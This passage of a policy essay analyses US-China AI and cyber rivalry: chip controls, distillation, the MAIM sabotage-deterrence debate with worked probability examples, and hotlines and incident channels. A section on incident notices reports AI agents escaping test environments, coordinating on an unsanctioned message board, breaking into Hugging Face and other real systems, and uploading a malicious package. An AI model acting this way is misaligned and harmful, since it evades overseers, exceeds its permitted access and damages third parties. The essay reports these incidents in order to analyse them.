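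Some security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its claims. China's foreign ministry, which says China opposes all hacking, routinely rejects such accusations. Even by Anthropic's account, the campaign's purpose was espionage, which both countries practise. The campaign is better evidence of how quickly Chinese operators adopt new tools than of what they would do with a decisive advantage.

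In autumn 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently in hacking operations by 2028. In Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims regarding Chinese AI* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered on 4 November that Britain was pouring the "new wine" of suppressing China's AI into the "old bottle" of cyberattacks. She also complained of missing evidence and called for new rules under the United Nations. Her complaint has some force against the forecast, since nobody can prove what has not happened yet. It has less force against the Centre's judgement that China already poses the most sophisticated cyber challenge to Britain, and she offered no evidence against that either.

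American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that three security agencies accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of doing this on an "industrial" scale. According to the House committees, major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the answers.

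Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. The technique is common, though American companies forbid its use to build competitors. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

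Copying shows a wish to catch up, which a frightened state and an ambitious one would both have. Chip controls may have encouraged it, since a company short of computing power gains more by learning from another company's finished model. But saving money would be enough of a reason to copy. The House committees themselves found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

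At a congressional hearing in June, some witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). A month later, former officials told Congress that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

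### American operations, and Washington's silence

A Chinese analyst could also point to growing US cyber activity. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports that General Rudd gave the figure to a House committee in April. The total was 25 per cent higher than in 2024, implying about 6,400 missions that year, and he expected a further rise in 2026.

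Rudd did not say what the 8,000 missions were. Some protected American networks, and more than two dozen were hunt-forward missions. Nobody outside the command can say how many of the rest involved breaking into anything, or how many concerned China. A frightened reader in Beijing would assume the numbers are high, and the Pentagon has given no reason to think they are lower.

Washington has been much more open about Venezuela and Iran. Rudd called the operation that removed Maduro and the 2026 war with Iran "prime examples" of how his command now works with the rest of the armed forces. A Chinese hawk can argue that neither country was about to attack American networks, so the United States uses cyber power to get what it wants from weaker states. An American official would answer that Maduro faced criminal charges and that Iran was seeking a bomb. Both countries were far weaker than China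 and had no nuclear weapons, so the operations show that the United States is willing to attack but are poor evidence of what it would risk against Beijing.

In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long campaign against the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The ministry said the NSA first broke into employees' phones in 2022 and later used 42 tools against the centre's network. It warned that tampering with the time signal could disrupt communications, finance and power supplies.

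The ministry's accusation would be serious by the test that American officials apply to Volt Typhoon, because a clock is more useful to a saboteur than to a spy. But the ministry is not a neutral source, and the NSA could have had an ordinary intelligence interest in the centre's research. American officials usually neither confirm nor deny such operations, and respond that China is the most active threat to American networks. Beijing tends to deny accusations instead, but outsiders learn about equally little from either response.

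### Which predictions hold

The spiral model predicts that officials will cite the other side, and they nearly always do. But the events do not closely follow a pattern of action and reaction. China's civilian AI plan predates the American one, its search for domestic chips predates the export controls, and the PLA's interest in commercial models predates Mythos. Fear of the other side seems to influence the general direction and pace of each country's effort, while particular programmes depend more on what planners already had under way.

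The domestic politics explanation is strongest on timing. The remote-access rule followed a scandal, and the House investigation supported an argument about American industry as well as one about the PLA. As this explanation predicts, estimates of the rival also tend to suit the speaker's purpose. On 20 November the House chairmen, who wanted more restrictions, said that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cyber operations. The same day Bessent, who was defending the chip policy, said that China's chipmakers were probably many years behind. Both statements could be true, since one concerned models and the other chips, but they give very different impressions of China's progress.

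The best evidence that one side is a real threat comes from conduct that doesn't depend on AI. Tools hidden in an American water system are consistent with a state preparing for war, and Chinese hawks can say the same of the American operation in Caracas. The AI purchases are weaker evidence, because both armed forces are buying defensive and offensive tools together.

The spiral and deterrence models differ most sharply over how one side would respond to costly, visible restraint by the other. Neither government has tried such restraint, so this difference remains untested. The H200 sales come closest, but they are a poor test of costly restraint because Nvidia made money from them.

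### What would settle the rest

Internal documents would help most with motives. For China, the most useful would be the orders to the Volt Typhoon operators, especially any instruction about when to use their access, and the PLA's reasons for wanting DeepSeek on a cyber range. For the United States, they would include records of the National Security Council's discussions before the October 2022 export controls. If officials mostly discussed PLA weapons, and added the language about a lead for a speech, the controls were closer to defence than Sullivan's phrase suggests. A breakdown of Cyber Command's 8,000 missions would also help, and Washington could release one without waiting decades for an archive to open.

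Natural experiments could test reactions sooner. The best would be a change in American policy for reasons unrelated to China, such as a budget dispute that froze Cyber Command's AI spending for six months or a court ruling that suspended the remote-access rule. If fear drives the PLA, its orders should ease after a while, but if they rise or stay level, ambition or habit becomes a more likely explanation. The November rule is a rough example, because the Nvidia scandal strongly influenced its timing.

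The PLA's procurement notices suit such a test because their deadlines are short, so a change in plans should show up within months. Suppose the PLA published 20 notices a month for AI in cyber attack and 20 for AI in medical records before Mythos, and 32 and 26 afterwards. Mythos gave the PLA no reason to buy medical records software, so the six extra medical notices suggest how fast demand was growing anyway. That leaves six of the 12 extra cyber notices as a possible reaction to Mythos. A researcher would still have to rule out other events that spring as the cause, and would have to find the notices, since those that CSET collected are no longer online.

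## Sabotaging a rival's AI programme as self-defence

American officials justify defending forward by pointing to attacks that hackers are already preparing. Some writers on AI use similar reasoning to argue that a government may sabotage a rival's research before any attack, if that research might soon make the rival impossible to resist. Most of these writers are American, but the argument suits whichever country is behind, which in AI has usually been China.

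### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named the idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt had chaired the US national commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data, at the time.

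"Superintelligence Strategy" shares Aschenbrenner's premise that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could overwhelm every other state, perhaps by finding a way to neutralise their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use it peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. The paper argues that they would therefore disrupt the project before it succeeded, starting with covert interference and going as far as physical damage. A government that foresaw this would not try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. On this argument, other nuclear powers would never allow the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner calls for.

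Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are urging anyone to attack. They think states will threaten sabotage anyway and want to make the threats more predictable. Their proposals include an agreed ladder of responses, so that no state starts with a missile strike, and talks about which activities would provoke a response. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

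Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, objected that threatening to sabotage another country's research is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that this confuses self-defence with aggression. They argued that the aggressor is the state that tries to gain power over everyone else, and that its attempt "can be considered an act of war".

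Hendrycks and Khoja's answer would fit either country's doctrine. A Chinese officer could call an American bid for superintelligence a first shot at the political level, which under active defence would permit China to fire first at the tactical level. An American could describe sabotaging a Chinese programme as disrupting a threat at its source. Hendrycks and Khoja mean a real attempt at total dominance, but the White House and the Pentagon both use the word "dominance" for their AI policy, so a Chinese planner could easily quote them as evidence of such an attempt.

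### The logic of striking early

Strategists distinguish a *pre-emptive* attack, on an enemy that is about to strike, from a *preventive* one, on a rival that may later become too strong to resist. Sabotaging a laboratory is preventive, although its advocates often call it pre-emption. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out a framework for judging when advanced AI might tempt states into such attacks. According to the newsletter Import AI, the framework has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well the preventive options would work, what they would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

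Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing rates a decisive American lead as a loss of 100 and an attack that would permanently end the American programme as a loss of 50, counting retaliation and the risk of a wider war. If its only alternative were never to act, Beijing would attack whenever it thought such a lead more likely than not.

But Beijing can also wait a year before deciding. If the Americans break through during that year, Beijing loses 100. If they don't, suppose there is one chance in four that the danger passes, because the two governments reach an agreement or the technology stalls. Otherwise Beijing attacks at the end of the year and loses the same 50. If *h* is the chance of a breakthrough in any one year, the expected loss from waiting is 100*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.75 × 50, or 37.5 + 62.5*h*. This is less than the loss from attacking now as long as *h* is below 20 per cent.

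| Average time Beijing expects before a breakthrough | Chance in any one year | Expected loss from waiting a year | Loss from striking now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5 per cent | 41 | 50 | Wait |
| 10 years | 10 per cent | 44 | 50 | Wait |
| 5 years | 20 per cent | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| 2 years | 50 per cent | 69 | 50 | Strike |

Only Beijing's estimate changes across the four rows, so the American programme could be identical in all of them. If the breakthrough were ten years away and Beijing thought it was two, Beijing would start a war that the true odds did not justify. The Chinese experts whose articles CSET studied tended to overestimate American military AI, and American executives who announce that superintelligence is close may encourage the same mistake.

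The losses an attacker expects matter as much as the timeline. If Washington convinced Beijing that retaliation would raise its losses to 80, Beijing would wait unless the yearly chance exceeded 50 per cent. A covert operation that worked equally well with losses of 10 would be worth launching at a yearly chance of about 3 per cent. If such sabotage works, governments would therefore be tempted by it long before they were tempted by open war.

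### Seeing the project, stopping it and surviving the reply

The threat of sabotage can deter a state from rushing to build superintelligence only if its rivals can detect the attempt in time, stop it (repeatedly if necessary), and do so without starting a war worse than the danger they want to prevent. Critics doubt that rivals can meet any of these conditions.

It is easier to find a rival's data centres than to tell what they are being used for. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big, and give off too much heat, to hide underground easily, and that most laboratories have lax security. But a satellite photograph does not show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or designing a new model. Even a well-placed spy would have to judge how close the work was to success, which the researchers themselves may not know.

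The proposal also needs a *red line*, a threshold that everyone knows will bring a response. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, since a government can tell when it has been hit by a nuclear bomb. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, treats this clarity as part of why nuclear deterrence works. AI research has no equivalent event. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could add computing power so gradually that no single step would seem worth a war.

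Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about attacks, because a government knows when it is committing one, but a company that automates one more part of its research may not realise that anyone regards this as a provocation. The researcher David Abecassis also argued that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take months or years.

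Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, is the most sceptical that sabotage would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Covert methods such as cyberattacks would be less drastic, but Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists hoped. Sulmeyer expects AI to change this, mainly by easing the shortage of expert hackers. If he is right, a state's ability to sabotage its rival's AI will grow as its own AI improves, so the state with the most to fear from falling behind will be the least able to do so.

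Sabotage must also be repeatable, because repairing a damaged project takes less time than starting again. In the worked example, suppose a covert operation costs 10 and delays the American programme by only a year. Five years of delay would then cost 50, as much as the open attack, even if every operation succeeded.

Rehman and colleagues found a subtler flaw. A government loses its project whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is sabotaged, so it may as well defy. Suppose the project is worth 100 and sabotage would stop it seven times in ten. Defying the threat is then worth 30 on average, while obeying is worth nothing. The threat deters only if the other harms of defiance, such as wasted money or the danger of war, amount to more than 30.

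Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race to superintelligence anyway. They think sabotage would still be useful, because it would push the state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend heavily on protection. This is a more modest aim than preventing the attempt.

The last condition is the most awkward because war is what could make defiance too dangerous. Delaney gives reasons to expect Washington to back down after a Chinese attack. Voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about superintelligence, and a China frightened enough to attack would probably agree to limit its own programme too. But he also notes that American hawks might regard backing down as weakness, and that Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

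Delaney assigns a probability to each part of the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70 per cent |
| China then attacks and delays the American work by at least six months | 60 per cent |
| The United States backs down | 60 per cent |
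| All three | About 25 per cent |

If each of his three estimates were ten percentage points lower, the chance of all three would be 15 per cent, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39 per cent. He treats them as largely independent, but he also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. American resolve to hit back could therefore make both of the last two steps less likely. His figure also leaves most of the probability to other outcomes, including one in which China attacks and the United States does not back down.

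### Why racing might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman share the premise that superintelligence would be decisive, but use it to argue against racing. They identify three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war with a nuclear power. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then Washington would have no reason to fear their building it first. Washington might hide its progress, but that would be very difficult. Or the rivals might believe they could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

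Better security does not solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if it cannot steal American research. The strictest security would also concentrate the work at a few sites, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Most Americans who favour a race want to protect democracy from a Chinese superintelligence, but winning might not protect it either. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people who controlled a system able to overpower foreign armies would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country.

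They admit that fear can still make racing look sensible. In their example, Washington thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it does not, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which Washington considers just as bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would build. But the example leaves out the risk of war. If building also brought a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack, the total chance of disaster would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or about 24 per cent, and holding back would be safer. Holding back becomes the safer choice once the chance of such an attack passes about 11 per cent.

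Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race resembles Rousseau's stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They rate mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, both racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. (Their printed table swaps the values for racing alone and holding back alone, but the intended order is clear from the text.) With these values, Washington should hold back if it thinks the chance of Chinese restraint is above one in nine, compared with one in two in the earlier example of a hacking system. Even quite suspicious governments could cooperate at this lower threshold, which comes entirely from how bad Katzke and Futerman think a race would be.

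RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation would give the US and China the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding decisive weapons, the option of a pre-emptive strike or repeated interaction makes the rivalry less stable, although repetition often helps players cooperate in such games. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

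Mathematics cannot settle this disagreement, because the models rest on different assumptions about what the two governments want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care mainly about survival, as in the spiral model. A proponent of the deterrence model would reply that an expansionist state might value racing alone at more than 10, in which case no amount of trust would make it hold back.

Others reject the premise that superintelligence would be decisive. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, because scientists still have to test discoveries and factories still have to make things. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that opponents adapt in war and that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily. It concludes that leaders who believe this will have little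 reason to race in secret or to attack. In the worked example, such a belief reduces the loss of 100. Once the loss falls below 50, Beijing would never attack, however soon it expected the breakthrough. But the danger depends on what leaders in Beijing and Washington believe, so a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage is as dangerous as a correct one.

### Would the threat calm the rivalry or speed it up?

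Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could lead to cooperation. Governments will not let foreign inspectors into their data centres just because researchers recommend it, but they might if the alternative were sabotage. Each side could then check the other's conduct. The threat would also give a security-seeking state in second place a better option than racing.

They compare such sabotage with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which they described in September 2025 as ongoing pre-emption. The comparison looks weaker now, because by March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which Iran did not, so the risks of either trying this against the other are much greater.

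Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. The Cold War was fairly stable because enough of each side's weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side must stay able to strike first and must keep its own projects exposed. Mazarr, Rehman and another colleague warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and misreads what it sees.

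The two camps disagree most sharply about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse its AI facilities and harden them against attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the country's AI industry more resilient. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than to win or slow it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and would take a state's hardening of its projects while refusing to negotiate as "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

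That inference is much too strong. A state whose rival has just threatened to sabotage its laboratories has good reason to protect them, whatever its aims. Suppose Washington is 60 per cent confident that Beijing is a security seeker rather than an expansionist, and thinks a security seeker would harden its data centres 90 per cent of the time and an expansionist would always do so. If Beijing hardens them, Washington's confidence should fall only to about 57 per cent. A government that followed Hendrycks and Khoja would instead treat a defensive step as proof of aggression, which is the mistake that drives escalation in the spiral model.

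Hardening could also make the remaining options worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as promising in some respects because it slows both countries. But if projects became resistant to every quieter form of sabotage, the threat would rest on missiles alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want the United States to build data centres far from towns and military bases, and not to give them the strongest possible security. An American government is unlikely to tell voters that it has left its most valuable research easy to sabotage so that China will feel safer.

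To threaten sabotage, a state would also need access to its rival's networks well beforehand, and gaining that access looks like aggression. American agencies already interpret Chinese access to water and power networks as preparation for war.

The weaker side would not be the only one to consider sabotage. In a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), Jacob Stokes imagines a world in which AGI is close or has already arrived. He wrote that if China were about to reach AGI first, the American government should consider strikes on Chinese data centres, including preventive ones. A Chinese planner who read this would have a new reason to protect those data centres, to hurry, and to prepare to strike first.

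Hurrying may be the worst of these responses. The danger is that each side would launch an unfinished and unsafe system just to be ahead of the other, according to a Lowy Institute commentary on why deterrence cannot stop an AGI race. A state that expected sabotage would have the same incentive, since a project is safest from attack once it has succeeded.

While the two countries distrust each other this much, an open threat of sabotage would probably speed up a spiral. It might work better after they had agreed what counts as a dangerous project and how to check for one, but by then they would need the threat less. Mazarr would start instead with a formal promise by each government not to attack the other's AI programme. He concedes that neither would fully believe the other's promise. But each would give up little by making one, since on his account neither could carry out such an attack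 without nuclear weapons. An intruder found in a laboratory's network would then be evidence that a government had broken its promise.

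## Hotlines, incident notices and pledges of human control

A promise not to attack the other side's AI programme would be a confidence-building measure, like a hotline or an incident notice. Such measures affect the spiral by changing what each government concludes when it sees something alarming. Rivals can accept these measures because they require only small concessions, but the measures can do little about a dispute that does not come from misreading the other side, such as the one over Taiwan.

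The best-known list of these measures for military AI is in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. They started with what rivals did in the Cold War, which included sharing information, letting observers watch exercises, agreeing rules for encounters and limiting some operations, and then considered what would suit AI. Their ideas range from talks between scholars to an agreement on incidents involving autonomous craft.

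| Measure | Misreading it could prevent | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Taking an accident or an exercise for the start of an attack | Deliberate attacks, and calls that nobody answers |
| Notice of an AI incident | Taking a runaway AI agent for a state hacker | Intrusions that governments order |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous craft | Taking a software fault for an order to ram or fire | How many craft each side has, and how far they can go |
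| Marks or signals on autonomous craft | Thinking that a person is steering | What the craft is for |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Fearing that a machine could start a nuclear war | AI that advises the person who decides |
| Shared methods of testing | Thinking the other side's AI is more reckless than it is | Systems that neither side admits to having |

Even a modest measure such as marking software-steered boats has a drawback. When a small unmanned boat swerves towards a destroyer, the captain has seconds to decide whether to fire. If the boat carried an agreed light showing that software was steering it, the captain would have reason to suspect a fault and sound a warning first. But an enemy could also use the light to identify boats it could sink without killing anyone, so a navy might switch it off in a crisis.

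### Rules between navies

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first long message offering a settlement. Washington and Moscow installed a direct teletype link the next year. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the coast of Egypt, a Soviet partner. American carrier aircraft took off towards the ship, and President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow where they were going and why. The message let the Soviets distinguish a rescue from an attack, which they could not have done from radar alone.

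American and Soviet warships spent years shadowing and jostling each other. In 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet destroyers on two successive days, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the two navies promised not to aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other's ships in mock attacks. They also agreed to use signals when manoeuvring close together and to give a few days' warning of dangerous exercises. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

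The agreement eased the spiral by making naval behaviour less ambiguous. Before 1972, a turret swinging towards a ship might have been harassment or the start of an attack. Once both navies had renounced the harassment, captains could relax when the turrets stayed still. The navies kept growing, however, and the rules did nothing about deliberate confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea because Moscow denied their right to sail through its waters. Neither side had misread the other, and the two governments dealt with the dispute separately in 1989 by agreeing on an interpretation of the law.

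The Chinese and American equivalent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, set up regular meetings between the two armed forces but gave captains and pilots no rules for encounters. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official with authority to talk. The two forces added rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air a year later.

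Beijing cancelled the consultations in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks stopped just as Chinese ships and aircraft were crowding round the island, when a misreading was most likely, and resumed only in April 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met from 18 to 20 November 2026, reviewed how both sides had applied the rules that year, and chose topics for 2027. Such talks can resume after a long suspension, but they may be unavailable during a crisis.

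### The 2015 cyber pledge

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. They also arranged regular talks on cybercrime and a hotline for urgent cases. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so it would not have barred the recent theft of records on more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office, which American officials linked to China.

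The security firm FireEye studied 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that their break-ins had dropped from dozens a month to a handful. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye suggested other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the criminal charges the United States brought against five PLA officers in May 2014. The Obama administration had also been preparing sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

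The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the US Justice Department charged two hackers it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to lose by breaking the agreement.

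Obama and Xi's pledge probably helped for about two years, adding to pressure that was already working. Because it banned a specific act, American officials could at least say that China had broken it. A violation of a promise to act "responsibly" would have been much harder to show.

### When an accident looks like an attack

Unlike a captain who can see another ship's gun turret, the victim of a computer intrusion usually sees only what the intruder did. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

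If those agents had entered a Chinese bank instead, its security staff would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from the computers of a leading American company. They would most likely have suspected a government operation. Beijing already regards leading American laboratories as close to the Pentagon, and under its doctrine of active defence it decides for itself whether it has been attacked. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, a Beijing institute that takes part in unofficial talks with Americans, has warned that other countries could easily mistake such incidents for intentional escalation.

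Hugging Face is an American company, but in the real episode an open model from China's Z.ai, the international name of Zhipu, helped to contain the agents, according to the Tsinghua centre. This was a rare case of one country's AI helping to contain the other's, and American officials usually discuss Zhipu's models as a threat.

Other laboratories had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers in any country might have downloaded it. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were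 real.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese investigators trace an intrusion at a power company to an American laboratory's servers and think it 70 per cent likely that someone ordered it. In 100 such cases, 70 would be attacks and 30 would be accidents. Suppose also that Washington reports 24 of the 30 accidents through an agreed channel and falsely reports 14 of the 70 attacks as accidents. A notice would then raise the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 30 per cent to 63 per cent (24 in 38). Officials who were about to recommend retaliation would have a reason to wait.

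Only six of the 62 cases without a notice are accidents, so when no notice comes, the chance of an accident falls from 30 to about 10 per cent. A working channel therefore makes an unreported accident more dangerous than it would be with no channel. Governments can also hear about accidents late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If Washington heard in time about only half of the accidents that it reports in the example, a notice would raise the chance of an accident from 30 to just 46 per cent.

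Speed also makes a notice more believable. A government that reports an intrusion before the victim notices it gives away an operation that might have succeeded, which a real attacker would seldom do. Once the victim has found the intruder, an attacker has a strong reason to claim the intrusion was an accident. The channel's usefulness therefore depends on how quickly laboratories tell their own governments, which the two presidents cannot settle between themselves.

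### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have issued separate accounts of each step, and the differences are informative.

| Occasion | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Candid and constructive; raised misuse of AI, including by China | In-depth, professional and constructive; objected to American restrictions |
| Biden–Xi meeting in Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
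| Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing, May 2026 | No formal announcement at first | The two leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI |
| Trump–Xi meeting in Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November, and an incident channel | An AI dialogue, next round in November, and an incident channel |
| Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, November 2026 | People must be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | AI must always remain under human control |

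The first AI talks between the US and Chinese governments took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the results modest. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, notes that the talks produced no joint statement or project. The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led one delegation, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the other. According to the article, Chinese diplomats saw AI talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, somewhat like earlier climate talks, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing a security risk.

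The Lima statement six months later was the first in which the two presidents said that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It required little of Washington, because the Pentagon had already announced the same policy in 2022. But it addressed the fear that enemy software could launch missiles by itself. A general who believes this cannot rely on the other side's leaders to hesitate, and may want to launch quickly too. The statement did not cover the software that warns of incoming missiles and advises on how to respond, so a president could keep full control and still act on a machine's mistake.

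When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China was keener than the United States to announce AI talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the two countries had agreed to hold talks. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to impose guardrails while the two countries were competing, though he also said he wanted some. Bessent described a protocol to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors, a goal both governments can share without trusting each other.

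Talks followed in New York in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, which Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead. In 2024, diplomats and security specialists had negotiated on AI instead. Bessent and He are powerful enough to get things done, but they also bargain over tariffs and soya beans, and any AI hotline they agree can become part of that bargaining.

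The presidents approved the dialogue and the channel later that week. In a passage reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the channel would be for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese release, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), still used "AI".

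The name may affect which incidents each government reports. An American official could decide that a faulty delivery drone has nothing to do with super intelligence, while a Chinese official might expect a notice about it. Beijing also sees AI partly as a matter of the Communist Party's security, as the political scientist Erica Lonergan points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). It might therefore treat a fake video of a Chinese leader, made with an American model, as a serious incident, while Washington might see it as an ordinary nuisance.

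The two armed forces also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). These military talks may matter more than the AI dialogue if an autonomous weapon behaves unexpectedly, since the commanders who would decide whether to shoot back do not report to the treasury or the commerce ministry.

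It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen, where the two sides would share methods for testing models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and noted that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, and either government could count that conversation as the exchange. Neither appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials by early December. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the two presidents expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

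### Any military decision, or only the major ones

In remarks to CNBC the next day, quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways with different meanings: that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

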